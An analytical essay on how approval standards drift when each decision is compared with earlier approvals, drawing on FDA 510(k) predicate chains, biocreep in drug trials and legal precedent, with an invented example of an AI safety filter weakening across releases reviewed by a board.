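Stern estimated that a 7.2-month delay costs a company more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Small firms find this expense hardest to bear. In her 2014 summary, the share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. If precedent makes it cheaper to follow but not to go first, it may steer small companies toward imitation.

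Patients lose time too. European doctors could use the MitraClip, a device for repairing a heart valve, from March 2008, but the FDA had still not approved it when Stern discussed the case in 2013. The extra testing may have had some value, though. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2015) compared American and European device rules and found patterns consistent with valuable learning from the stricter American requirements. Earlier access is therefore a clearer gain when it comes from better instructions than when it comes from skipped tests.

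Lighter requirements can also encourage new products. Rogers (2023, *Regulating the Innovators*) compared established types of device that the FDA had deregulated with types it had not. Deregulation increased the number and quality of new technologies, especially from smaller and less experienced firms, and lowered the prices of procedures that used the devices. This method handles selection bias better than simply comparing approval routes, but it measures the effect of lighter regulation as a whole rather than precedent alone. For drugs, the Mercatus Center found one fewer product in development, on average, in disease categories where past reviews had taken three months longer. That may be partly because some diseases are hard both to treat and to study.

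Relying on past approvals gives reviewers time for other work. The FDA received 4,151 510(k)s in fiscal 2025. If each had taken as many hours to review as a De Novo request, the agency would have needed about 2.5 million more staff hours. That equals about 1,200 full-time employees, slightly more than the roughly 1,180 full-time equivalents its Office of Product Evaluation and Quality had working on the device program that year. The actual saving is smaller because many 510(k) devices are simpler than De Novo ones, but an agency could hardly give every routine device a fresh review without many more staff or much longer queues.

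Applicants also value knowing how long a decision will take. BTIG's analyst told clients that timing matters especially to smaller companies, which must plan how long their money will last. Among the high-risk applications from fiscal 2023 that did not go to the advisory committee, the fastest fifth received a decision within about 179 days, while the slowest fifth waited about 449 days or more.

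## How can a series of reasonable approvals lower a standard?

A review body that compares each new case with the last one it approved can lower its standard a long way through a series of small steps. In an invented example, an AI company has a filter that stops 99.0% of dangerous requests. Its review board approves a new release if the share stopped is no more than 0.5 percentage points lower than in the previous release. The table shows the worst case, in which the share falls by the full 0.5 points with every release.

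| Releases since the original | Share of dangerous requests that get through, if the board compares with the last release | Share that get through, if it compares with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 6.0% | 1.5% |

After ten releases, the filter misses 6% of dangerous requests, up from 1%, although the board applied its rule correctly every time. If the board had compared every release with the original filter, the failure rate could not have exceeded 1.5%.

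If the original failure rate is *f*₀, the allowance is *m* and the board has approved *n* releases, the failure rate can be as high as *f*₀ + *nm* with a moving baseline and *f*₀ + *m* with a fixed one.

Releases will rarely all use the full allowance, but smaller losses also add up. If the failure rate rises by an average of *d* percentage points per release, it reaches *f*₀ + *nd* after *n* releases. At 0.1 points per release, a 1% failure rate grows to 1.5% after five releases and 2% after ten. If improvements offset losses, *d* is zero and a moving baseline does no damage on average. But a company may have reasons to weaken a filter gradually, such as customer complaints about blocked harmless requests or a cheaper version that is almost as good.

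### Errors in the tests

The board doesn't know a filter's true failure rate and has to estimate it from a test of limited size. Suppose testers send *N* dangerous requests to each of two models whose true failure rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂. The measured difference varies around the true one with a standard error of

√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*N* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*N*]

With 1,000 requests per model and true failure rates of 1% for the old filter and 2% for the new one, the standard error of the measured difference is about 0.54 percentage points. The new filter is one point worse, twice the allowance, but about one time in five its measured loss will be 0.5 points or less and the board will approve it.

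The board can protect itself by requiring the whole 95% confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the results, to lie within the allowance. A filter exactly at the limit then passes only 2.5% of the time. But this takes a much bigger test, with about 8,300 requests to each model if a new filter exactly as good as the old one is to pass nine times in ten. Even with this rule, if ten successive releases are all just over the limit, the chance that the board wrongly approves at least one is about 22%.

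### Biocreep in drug trials

Statisticians have studied the same problem in drug trials, where they call it biocreep. When a disease already has an effective treatment, giving trial patients a placebo is often unethical. Researchers may instead run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new drug is at most slightly less effective than an existing one. A slightly weaker drug can be worth having if it is safer, cheaper or easier to take. But if each new drug becomes the comparison for the next trial, and each is slightly weaker than the last, regulators could eventually approve a drug that works no better than a placebo.

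*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated how often this would happen. In the first of 11 trials in each run, patients on a placebo suffered the bad outcome, such as death, at 1.5 times the rate of patients on a drug. Each of the next ten trials compared a new, randomly generated drug with the current standard. A drug passed if the trial showed that it kept at least half of the standard's effect, and it became the new standard if it also appeared to work better. A drug counted as ineffective if the ratio of the placebo's bad-outcome rate to the drug's was 1.10 or lower, and as harmful if the ratio was below 1.

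This rule allows a fast decline, but most of the simulations showed nothing like it. If each drug kept exactly half of the previous one's effect on the logarithmic scale used in the study, the ratio would fall from 1.5 to 1.22, then 1.11, then 1.05. The table gives the highest rates across nine assumptions about how good the new drugs were, for trials that stopped after 100 bad outcomes.

| Conditions | Runs that approved an ineffective drug | Runs that approved a harmful drug |
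|---|---|---|
| Each drug works equally well in every trial | up to 6.0% | up to 1.0% |
| The share of patients who can benefit varies at random | up to 13.3% | up to 3.1% |
| That share falls steadily from 95% to 45% | up to 16.3% | up to 4.9% |
| The share falls, and analysts ignore uncertainty about the older drug | up to 48% | up to 36% |

In the setting that Everson-Stewart and Emerson examined most closely, the first drug was somewhat better than the average newcomer and each drug's effect stayed constant. An ineffective drug was approved in only 0.6% of runs, and after 11 trials the median standard was as good as the first drug. The standard tended to rise and fall rather than decline steadily.

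Creep became more common when the older drug had become less effective since its own trial, because analysts still assumed its original effect. A safety board can make the same mistake. If attackers have learned to get around April's filter, October's filter may match it and still stop far fewer than 99% of real attacks. Bigger trials helped less here. Increasing the number of bad outcomes per trial from 100 to 500 cut the highest rate of ineffective approvals from 6.0% to 1.0% when drug effects were constant, but only from 16.3% to 10.2% when the share of responsive patients was falling.

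Ignoring uncertainty in the earlier estimate did the most damage. Everson-Stewart and Emerson show how to account for it using two lung cancer drugs, docetaxel and pemetrexed. The trial of docetaxel against a placebo had given only a rough estimate of its benefit. To show that it kept half of that benefit, pemetrexed would have had to look about 1% better than docetaxel in a trial with 400 deaths. If analysts had treated the estimate as exact, pemetrexed could have passed the same test while looking about 9% worse.

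The kind of drug that companies submitted also mattered. In one setting, ineffective drugs were approved in none of the runs when new drugs came from a fixed pool, but in 23% of runs when each new drug was typically a little weaker than the standard at the time, even with the correct statistics. The second case is probably the closest match to a company that builds each release by modifying the last.

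However, comparing each new drug with the old one that would make it easiest for a useless drug to pass, rather than the one that seemed most effective, made little difference. To exploit this choice, an applicant would need to know which old drug's benefit earlier trials had overestimated, and applicants usually can't know that. An AI company may know more about the weaknesses of its own earlier models, so a board shouldn't be much reassured by this result.

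Poorly run trials also favor approval, because they hide differences between treatments. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly passing a drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Similarly, unskilled testers may find few failures in either of two AI models and conclude that the models are equally safe.

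### Has biocreep happened?

Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, collected the allowances used in 174 trials and simulated how often a treatment that passed would be worse than the older one. In their middle scenario, 69% of the treatments that entered trials were worse, compared with 52% of those that passed. Testing removed some of the worse treatments, but not enough to prevent a decline on average.

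The 69% is an assumption, and an earlier study by the same Freiburg group casts some doubt on it. In *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (2011), Beryl and Vach gathered results from 63 completed trials and were surprised to find that the new treatments did better than the old ones on average. They concluded that biocreep was "not imminent, at least on average". Gladstone and Vach's optimistic scenario, which assumes that half of new treatments are worse, may therefore be closer to the truth. In that scenario, about 36% of the treatments that pass are worse than what came before, but the gains from the others outweigh the losses.

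For *New Drug Approval* (2010), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 175 new drug applications submitted between fiscal 2002 and 2009. The FDA had approved 18 of them based on non-inferiority trials, mostly with an allowance of 5% to 20%. GAO found no evidence of biocreep. FDA officials said later trials would most likely keep using the older comparison drug unless the newer one had proved superior, a practice that lets the baseline rise but not fall.

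The audit is better evidence about the FDA's procedures than about how well the drugs work. Some of the comparison drugs had themselves been approved through a comparison with another drug. GAO also acknowledged that no one can tell how far a drug's effect has slipped without a placebo group. According to *A victim of its own progress*, however, the risk of biocreep "is not theoretical" in migraine prevention, where several similar drugs now compete.

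### When a fixed baseline does worse

Creep is easier with software than with drugs, because companies can update software cheaply and often. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated automatic rules for approving updates to diagnostic software. They tracked the share of sick patients the software identified and the share of healthy patients it cleared. The rules allowed an update to be up to five percentage points worse on one measure if it was better on the other.

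In one simulation, a company kept submitting updates that made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating which measure got worse. A rule that compared each update with the latest approved version let through about nine updates on average, and both measures fell from about 79% to 72%. A rule that compared each update with the original version kept both at about 78%.

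The result was the opposite in a simulation where the software first improved and then alternately got worse and better. Both measures ended at about 80% with the moving baseline and 75% with the fixed one. The original version had scored only about 70%, so the fixed rule kept accepting any version that wasn't much worse than that, even after patients had come to rely on a better one.

A stricter rule did well in both simulations. It required each update to pass a comparison with every version approved so far, and it limited the total risk of error. When updates brought large improvements, however, it approved them more slowly, so average accuracy over the simulated period was nearly two points lower than with the moving baseline.

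### Wrong approvals stay on file

A board's standard can also drift even if the board makes no allowance for small losses. Suppose its members make as many lenient mistakes as strict ones. When they wrongly approve a model, it becomes a reference case for later applications. When they wrongly refuse one, the company has every reason to revise its application and reapply, and once the board approves it, nobody is likely to cite the refusal. Over time, most of the mistakes left among the reference cases are lenient ones.

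Returning applicants also get more chances to pass by luck. The filter that was a full point worse had about a 20% chance of passing one test of 1,000 requests per model. With three independent attempts, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 49%. Feng and colleagues treat such repeated testing as a separate source of error from biocreep. It is a particular problem for software because a company can easily submit another version. If the company fixes the fault before returning, the refusal has worked, but resubmission is dangerous when the revisions only improve the paperwork or change nothing that matters.

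Wrong approvals tend to last longer than wrong refusals, but two things can narrow the gap. Harm in use can expose a wrong approval, as when a manufacturer recalls a medical device, though someone must trace the harm back to the decision. Wrong refusals can also go uncorrected if applicants give up, which small companies may do more often than large ones. The gap should therefore be widest where applicants are rich and persistent and where nobody reopens old approvals.

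### What an uneventful record can show

Members may feel reassured if the models they approved earlier have caused no trouble. Suppose a company has deployed 20 models without a serious incident. If each deployment had the same independent probability *p* of an incident, the chance of 20 quiet ones would be (1 − *p*)²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest incident rate that the record can't rule out with 95% confidence:

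*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9%

After *n* deployments without an incident, the 95% upper confidence limit on the incident rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* when *n* is fairly large. To rule out an incident rate of 1% with the same confidence, the company would need 299 deployments without an incident.

Even the 13.9% limit applies only if the 20 models were alike in the ways that affect safety and someone would have noticed an incident. If each model was more capable than the last, the newest kind may have been deployed only once, and one deployment without an incident is compatible with an incident rate of up to 95%. An uneventful record rules out extreme danger among the models it covers, since if half of such models caused incidents, the chance of 20 deployments without one would be about one in a million. But it can't show that a board's earlier caution was unnecessary, as members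 may be tempted to conclude.

### Changes too small to argue about

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh described several ways one decision can make a later one more likely. The most relevant to safety review is what he calls small change tolerance. He explains in *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent*, an installment of the article on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, that vague rules leave judges a range of decisions most observers will accept as reasonable. A judge who stays within that range meets little resistance.

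Volokh gives several reasons why a court can move from A to B to C to D when it would never have gone straight from A to D. Judges on a panel can't debate every detail of every case, and they don't want to fight prickly colleagues over minor points. A later judge who finds that earlier courts imposed liability in four similar situations may quickly conclude that the rule covers everything in between, because judges save most of their "skepticism budget" for rulings that stand apart from the rest. Scholars and journalists have little interest in writing about a slight mistake. Judges are also used to defending their decisions as fully within precedent, so they may play down how far they have widened a rule, "even to themselves".

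His argument about courts rests on reasoning about how busy judges behave, not on measurements, but a safety board has many of the same incentives. A member who objects to a loss of half a point will seem pedantic, and the product team can fairly reply that the board accepted a similar loss last time. Anyone who reads the file can at least add up the filter's losses. It is much harder to add up changes of different kinds, such as a longer period of unsupervised work, a new ability to use software tools and a slightly narrower test.

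Volokh also points out that people who strongly oppose D may want to fight A. A reviewer who always followed that advice would refuse many harmless releases because of what they might lead to, which is a serious drawback if the board has some other way to stop before D.

### How precedent can hold a standard up

Past decisions can also improve a standard. *The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2006) shows how with a mathematical model of dog bites. An unleashed dog's aggressiveness, *a*, and the crowdedness of the place, *d*, each range from 0 to 1. Ideally, the owner is liable whenever *a* + *d* is at least 1. The first judge considers only aggressiveness and holds owners liable if *a* is above, say, ½. This rule is wrong in a quarter of cases, because it excuses some owners of gentle dogs on playgrounds and punishes some owners of fierce dogs in empty forests.

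A later judge has to respect that threshold but can distinguish the new case by taking the location into account. The owner of a gentle dog might now be liable only if crowdedness is above ¾, and the owner of a fierce dog if it is above ¼. The share of wrong answers falls to one eighth. In general, if the first judge set the threshold at *A*₁ and the second would have preferred *A*₂, the share of wrong answers after the second decision is

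½ × [*A*₁² + (1 − *A*₁)²] × [*A*₂² + (1 − *A*₂)²]

Without the second judge, the last bracket is missing. That bracket can't be greater than 1, so distinguishing the case never increases the total number of mistakes.

Gennaioli and Shleifer conclude that legal change is good on average even if judges are heavily biased, as long as changing the law takes them little effort. They call this the Cardozo theorem, after the judge who wrote that the "eccentricities of judges balance one another". The benefit depends on courts refining old rules. A companion paper, *Overruling and the instability of law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2007), found that when courts replace old rules with new ones, the rules are unstable and rarely become efficient.

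A board could refine its rules in the same way, by treating the April approval as a precedent for supervised models only and setting a new requirement for models that work alone. But this may not work as well in safety review, for two reasons. First, Gennaioli and Shleifer's model splits biased judges equally between those who favor dog owners and those who favor victims, so the biases cancel out. In the model, the second judge's bias alone determines the balance between wrongly excused and wrongly punished owners. If every judge favored owners, the law could become more precise and still excuse far too many of them. A safety board's biases may well lean toward applicants, as Coleman suspected of ethics boards. Second, distinguishing a case takes effort, and judges in the model leave a rule alone when the effort outweighs the benefit to them. A board that decides in three days may not look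 for a distinction.

Psychological experiments suggest another way for standards to rise. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people a series of items and gradually made one kind rare. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, they saw neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they judged innocent ones unethical. This happened even when the researchers warned people about the effect and paid them to resist it. A board whose applicants have become safer might likewise begin to object to risks it once ignored.

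Rarity can have the opposite effect in other tasks. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that a large body of research, mostly on visual search, finds that people miss a higher proportion of targets when targets are rare. Searching hundreds of pages of test results for one alarming finding is more like visual search, while deciding whether a borderline model counts as dangerous is more like judging a purple dot. When problems are rare, the same board could therefore judge borderline models more strictly and miss more of the alarming findings in test results. And if people judge each case against recent ones, a run of increasingly dangerous models might make a borderline one look mild, which would lower the standard.

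### When to expect drift

A moving baseline doesn't produce a decline by itself, since it can also preserve improvements. Something has to push the cases downward, such as customers who dislike a safeguard or a company that builds each product as a slightly cheaper copy of the last. If both conditions hold, a board should expect its standard to fall unless it checks the accumulated loss. The decline will be faster if several of these are also true:

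- Reviewers treat test scores as exact, or rely on old scores although the threats have changed.
- Refused applicants can return as often as they like, while approvals stay closed.
- The board counts quiet use of earlier products as evidence about a more powerful one.
- The file gives no reasons for past approvals.

The number of approvals matters more than the number of years. A company that releases a model every month makes ten approvals in less than a year, while a drug maker might need decades. The first few approvals may look fine. In the declining-response simulation that Everson-Stewart and Emerson analyzed in detail, the runs that approved an ineffective drug typically first did so in the ninth of 11 trials. In those runs, the estimated effect of the first drug was about a fifth larger than in the others, so later approvals relied on an inflated record from the start.

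## What happened when medical devices and drugs were judged against earlier approvals?

US medical device regulation is probably the longest-running example of review based mainly on comparison with earlier products. About 98% of new devices that need FDA review before sale reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which depends on similarity to an earlier device, called a predicate. Drug companies must show that each new drug works, so earlier approvals have no formal role, but companies can still cite them when asking the FDA to accept weaker evidence.

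### How the comparison works

The lawyer Jeffrey Shapiro describes the flow chart that FDA reviewers follow in a defense of the system, *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (2014). It has up to six decisions:

1. The manufacturer names a predicate that counts as legally marketed.
2. Reviewers check that the new device has the same intended use. If it doesn't, the application fails.
3. They compare the design, materials, energy source and other technical features. If these are the same, they clear the device.
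4. If the features differ, reviewers ask whether the differences raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. If they do, the application fails.
5. If they don't, reviewers check that the manufacturer used acceptable methods to test the effects of the differences.
6. Reviewers decide whether the results show that the device is at least as safe and effective as its predicate.

Shapiro illustrates the fourth decision with an example from FDA guidance. The predicate device sits in a patient's throat and holds the airway open by moving soft tissue. The new device does the same job from outside, by applying a vacuum to the jaw and neck. It is less invasive, but it puts continuous suction on an area full of nerves and blood vessels. Nobody had to consider that risk for the predicate, so the comparison fails.

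The second decision leaves the FDA a lot of discretion. Cytori Therapeutics made two devices that extract stem cells from fat, and compared them with devices that collect cells from blood and bone marrow. The company said all the devices had the same purpose, deriving cells from tissue. The FDA included the type of tissue in the purpose, so it considered the intended uses different. In 2013 a federal appeals court deferred to the agency. As with the knives that resemble either guns or teaspoons, the result depended on the description of the category.

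Most devices get through without a new study on patients. Shapiro reports that the FDA's main device office asked for clinical data in fewer than 10% of 510(k) reviews. According to the Institute of Medicine, the agency cleared about 90% of submissions for low- and moderate-risk devices. Companies that fail for lack of data can apply again, and Shapiro says it is not uncommon for them to do so.

The law requires a new device to be as safe and effective as its predicate, so this process has no official allowance for a slightly worse product, unlike the drug trials in the research on biocreep. A worse device can still pass if the tests don't measure what goes wrong in patients, and laboratory tests may miss problems that take years to appear in the body.

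### A moving baseline that Congress chose

When Congress created the system in 1976, thousands of devices were already on sale. Manufacturers could use them as predicates even though the FDA had never reviewed them individually. Advisory panels sorted existing device types into risk classes, but Shapiro acknowledges that the panels generally did this without considering specific products in detail.

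Congress expected 510(k) clearance to play a minor, temporary role. But premarket approval for every new device would have taken enormous resources, so the FDA interpreted "substantially equivalent" broadly. It also let manufacturers compare a new device with one that had itself been cleared by comparison with an earlier device, a practice known as piggybacking. By 1989 officials worried that a court might reject this approach, and in 1990 they persuaded Congress to write it into law.

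A House report from that year explained that the standard "will evolve slowly as the prevailing level on the market changes". Congress openly adopted a moving baseline, hoping the standard would rise with the technology, so it would be wrong to call that choice drift, whatever one thinks of its results.

However, the 1990 law did not require manufacturers to choose a good predicate. The Institute of Medicine pointed out that a device inferior to the state of the art could still be cleared if its maker found an old one that was similar enough. A device can no longer serve as a predicate only if the FDA removes it from the market or a court finds that it was adulterated or misbranded. The FDA estimated that 29% of cleared devices had never gone on sale or were no longer available, and manufacturers could cite those too.

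A safer device therefore raises the legal standard only for manufacturers who choose it as their predicate. If a company brings out a safer pump, its competitors can still compare their next pumps with an older model, even a poor one.

Manufacturers tend to choose fairly recent predicates. Shapiro (2019), in *Does the 510(k) Program Need Predicate Modernization?*, reported on 400 clearances that cited 762 predicates, with a median age of four years and four months. He argues that companies have a reason to cite the newest suitable device, since the comparison then requires less new data. This incentive probably means that few manufacturers rely on obsolete devices, but it also makes chains of predicates get longer quickly.

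### Tracing the chains

The economist Omar Robles illustrates the worry about such chains with the example of adding sugar to coffee one granule at a time. Nobody can taste the difference between one cup and the next, but after thousands of granules the coffee is obviously sweeter. In *Mapping the Predicate Chain of 510(k) Devices* (2021), he started with the 532 orthopedic devices that the FDA cleared in 2020, used an algorithm to find their predicates in FDA documents, and then looked for the predicates of those predicates, and so on.

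| Steps back from the 2020 devices | Predicates, counting repeats | Different devices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 1,800 | over 1,400 |
| 2 | over 6,100 | over 2,700 |
| 3 | over 17,000 | over 3,400 |

The last column matters more for safety because each device three steps back appears about five times on average, so a fault in one could affect many later products. Almost all the predicates Robles found had themselves been cleared by comparison with earlier devices. Fewer than 1% of the distinct devices at the third step dated from before 1976.

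Missing records make the chains hard to follow. Robles could trace only 34% of the 2020 devices completely through three steps, and 9% through four. The Institute of Medicine found in 2011 that the FDA could not use its own data systems to trace the decisions that supported a current clearance. A reviewer usually couldn't have added up all the changes since the start of a chain.

*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. They typically cited a single predicate but had a median of 33 ancestors, spread over about seven generations, and one mesh had 165. These counts are too low, because in 128 cases the records did not identify a device's predicates.

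A long chain of approvals does not prove that a standard has fallen. If a hundred companies make nearly identical steel screws, the hundredth may be as safe as the first. The danger is predicate creep, which *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes as a cycle in which each new device differs slightly from its predicate in materials, power source or the part of the body where doctors use it.

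Reviewers can interrupt the cycle by asking for better evidence. Shapiro (2019) gives the example of a silicone block that surgeons carve into a cosmetic implant for the penis. Its four predicates, from 2002 and 2004, were meant for other parts of the body but were useful evidence about the silicone. To address the change of location, the manufacturer followed 100 patients for up to a year, checking for pain, infection and movement of the implant.

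Devices can also change between reviews. Manufacturers largely decide whether a modification is significant enough to need a new 510(k), and they don't have to report every minor change. The Institute of Medicine warned that a device on sale could end up very different from the one the FDA had cleared.

### Metal-on-metal hips

Some metal-on-metal hip implants, in which a metal ball turns in a metal socket, released chromium and cobalt into the surrounding tissue and damaged muscle and bone. Failing implants may have exposed thousands of people worldwide to large amounts of both metals, according to *Descriptive analysis of postmarket surveillance data for hip implants*. Some patients needed another operation, and some were left with long-term disabilities. Australian health authorities identified the problem only after surgeons were already using the implants.

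DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, recalled its ASR hips in 2010. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced one of them, the ASR XL, through decades of clearances to hips sold before 1976. Surgeons had abandoned some of those early designs because too many failed. The ASR XL reached American patients without a clinical trial because its manufacturer could cite a series of earlier hips that the FDA had accepted.

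Congress had meant high-risk devices to need premarket approval, and the FDA classed this type of hip as high-risk. But the 1976 law let types already on sale continue through 510(k) clearance until the agency either moved them to a lower class or called for full applications. In 1990 Congress told the FDA to decide on the remaining types and set a deadline of 1996. Shapiro counted about two dozen types still undecided in 2014, including a type of metal-on-metal hip. The FDA did not require premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips until 2016.

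Shapiro calls this a transitional problem that has no bearing on whether comparison suits moderate-risk devices. He is right that the hips are weak evidence against clearing a thermometer by comparison, but they are perhaps the best example of drift in device regulation. Congress had twice said that high-risk devices should normally need their own evidence. Yet the temporary arrangement for these hips continued for 40 years, and nobody seems to have decided that they should be a lasting exception.

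### Do bad predicates lead to bad devices?

Two studies in the January 10, 2023 issue of the medical journal JAMA tested whether problems pass from predicates to later devices. Both measured failure by recalls, which include repairs and corrections as well as removals from the market. A Class I recall, the most serious kind, means that a device is likely to cause serious harm or death.

In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), Kushal Kadakia and colleagues studied 156 devices that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. They could identify the predicates of 127 devices, and 56 of those devices (44.1%) had at least one predicate with a Class I recall.

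That percentage alone can't show that recalled predicates are dangerous, because the researchers selected devices that had already failed. They therefore also examined later devices that relied on the recalled ones. Of the 156 recalled devices, 104 had served as predicates for a total of 265 later ones. Devices whose predicates had a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely to have one themselves as devices descended from a matched group of predicates (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4), so the association is unlikely to be due to chance.

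*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart et al., 2023) covers a broader sample of 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. The researchers used an algorithm to extract the devices' predicates from public documents. By the end of 2020, companies had recalled 4,007 of the devices (11.4%) in one of the two more serious recall classes.

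| Feature of the application | Associated change in the chance of a recall |
|---|---|
| Predicates had three or more ongoing recalls, compared with none | 9.3 percentage points higher |
| One standard deviation more predicates | 1.25 points higher |
| Newest predicate older by one standard deviation | 0.78 points lower |

The first result is large but concerns few devices. Only 0.8% of applicants, or about 280, cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls, while 93.9% cited no predicates with ongoing recalls. The confidence interval is wide, from 2.8 to 15.8 points.

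The second result fits an earlier internal FDA analysis, which found more reports of harm for devices that cited more than five predicates. A device with many predicates may combine parts that nobody has tested together. Or it may be more complicated, and so might fail more often however the FDA reviewed it.

The third result is more surprising, since critics often complain about reliance on old devices. People have had more time to find faults in a predicate that has been on sale for years. Citing an old device may also make the chain of predicates shorter than citing last year's model would. But old predicates are probably most common for products that change slowly, like bone screws, and those may be safer anyway. The association is too small to settle the question.

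### Objections to the recall studies

The larger study has been criticized in print for depending on the algorithm that collects device identifiers. The concern is reasonable, since Robles found that many records, especially older ones, had no documents attached, and that some documents gave only a trade name that could refer to several versions of a device. If the algorithm misses predicates at random, real associations will tend to look weaker than they are, but if it misses more of them for certain manufacturers or types of device, the results could be wrong in either direction.

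Eric Henry, who advises companies on device regulation at the law firm King & Spalding, raised other objections in an interview that Schmitt (2023) reported in *Expert*. He said that manufacturers often fix the problem behind a recall, making the device safe again. He also said that a recall can result from a change made after the predicate was cleared, which a later device may not share. And if the predicate was recalled after the new device was cleared, nobody could have taken the recall into account.

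One of Shapiro's examples supports the first of these points. A manufacturer recalled a system of plates and screws for broken hips because the screw heads were breaking off. The company lengthened and reshaped the screw, then applied for a new clearance, citing the recalled system and a hip screw from 1982 as predicates. Tests showed that the new screw was stronger and its head no longer broke. A rule against recalled predicates would have made it harder to replace a faulty device with a better one.

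Henry's objections do less to explain the sixfold difference that Kadakia and colleagues found. If manufacturers usually fixed the fault and later devices did not inherit it, we would not expect serious recalls to be so much more common among those devices. But the difference may have causes other than a design flaw. A company with poor quality control might cite its own recalled device and then have trouble with the next one, and regulators may watch some types of device more closely than others.

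Neither study shows whether the FDA's standard fell over time, since neither compares what reviewers accepted in 2003 with what they accepted in 2018. They support the narrower claim that a bad approval can keep causing problems when later approvals rely on it. Kadakia and colleagues called for safeguards against problematic predicates, while Everhart and colleagues said regulators would need to weigh several factors before changing the rules, as MedTech Dive reported.

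### The case for the system

Shapiro compares 510(k) clearance to the common law, in which judges build rules case by case. The FDA generally treats its earlier clearances as settled and binding. Once it has accepted a new feature on one company's device, it can focus on how a competitor's version differs instead of studying the feature from scratch. Companies can also predict what the agency will want. Because devices vary so much, from contact lenses to artificial kidneys, a large collection of past decisions suits them better than a single set of technical standards. In 1976, Congress wanted the FDA to write such standards for moderate-risk devices, but the agency issued very few.

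Shapiro also argues that reviewers have become more demanding. Early applications could be short descriptions of the new device and its predicate, while later ones can include thousands of pages of laboratory, animal and clinical data. Courts kept repeating a figure of 20 hours per review from 1987 congressional testimony, a figure he says had become a myth by 2014. If the amount of evidence is a fair guide, the standard for moderate-risk devices may have risen. Longer applications do not guarantee safer devices, but they are evidence against the idea that every long chain of approvals leads to laxer review.

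Shapiro and the Institute of Medicine disagree most about what a clearance establishes. The Institute concluded that a clearance establishes only that a new device is equivalent to another "whose safety and effectiveness may never have been assessed". Shapiro replies that the law requires reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness for every device, and that the FDA provides this assurance in two steps. The agency first decides that a type of device is safe enough under certain controls, then checks that the new product belongs to that type and is no worse than its predicate.

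His answer works if the first step was sound. The FDA normally examined a specific product in detail for device types that entered through the newer De Novo process, but for types that date from 1976, the first step was often a panel's judgment about a whole category. That may be enough for a hospital bed, but it is much less reassuring for an implant whose materials have since changed several times.

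### The FDA's advice on choosing predicates

In 2018 the FDA proposed to publicize devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old, to encourage manufacturers to use newer ones. It said about 20% of recent clearances relied on predicates that old. Shapiro found 27% in his sample of 200, but half of those also cited a newer predicate. He thought an old predicate was often a sensible choice for device types that change slowly.

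The agency came to agree that age was a poor test. An old implant may have a long safety record, while a recent software device is more likely to have modern protection against hackers. In September 2023 the FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023) instead recommended that manufacturers look for a predicate that:

- passed its own review on the basis of well-established test methods;
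- has continued to perform safely, judging by reports of injuries and malfunctions;
- has no unresolved safety problem related to its design or use;
- has never had a recall because of its design.

If no such predicate exists, the manufacturer should explain how its own device addresses the known problems. The company that redesigned its breaking screw could have done this easily. The draft also recommends that manufacturers describe their choice of predicate in the public summary of the application, which would make chains of approvals easier to study.

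The advice would make it harder to rely on a device with known faults without giving reasons. But it is not binding and does not change the legal test. It also does little about gradual change, because none of the four recommendations involves checking how far a device has moved from the first one in its chain. A series of predicates with clean records could still lead to a product quite unlike the original.

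The guidance was still a draft in 2026, according to MedDeviceGuide's *FDA 510(k) Predicate Best Practices*. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists it only as "Under Construction", a category for documents the agency means to develop as resources permit. This doesn't mean the FDA has abandoned it, since guidance on surgical robots was on the same list and came out as a draft in September 2026. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency made completing the robot guidance a priority for fiscal 2027, along with guidance on devices that use AI.

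### Drugs and the record of exceptions

A company can't win approval for a new drug just by showing that it resembles an old one, unless the new drug is a generic copy or close to one. Since 1962 the law has required substantial evidence of effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The FDA usually took the plural to mean at least two convincing trials. In 1997 Congress confirmed that the agency could accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence.

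The FDA often makes exceptions for rare diseases, where it can be hard to find enough patients for even one large trial. In *Quantum of Effectiveness Evidence in FDA's Approval of Orphan Drugs* (2012), the lawyer Frank Sasinowski examined 135 drugs for rare diseases other than cancer that the agency had approved since 1983. He concluded that it had been flexible about its usual evidence requirements for about two thirds of them.

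A count like this gives companies a list of precedents, so the next applicant with a small trial can point to earlier drugs approved on similar evidence. But the list contains only approvals, so it can't show how often the FDA refused to be flexible. It also doesn't show that the standard was falling, since the FDA may always have been flexible about drugs for rare diseases.

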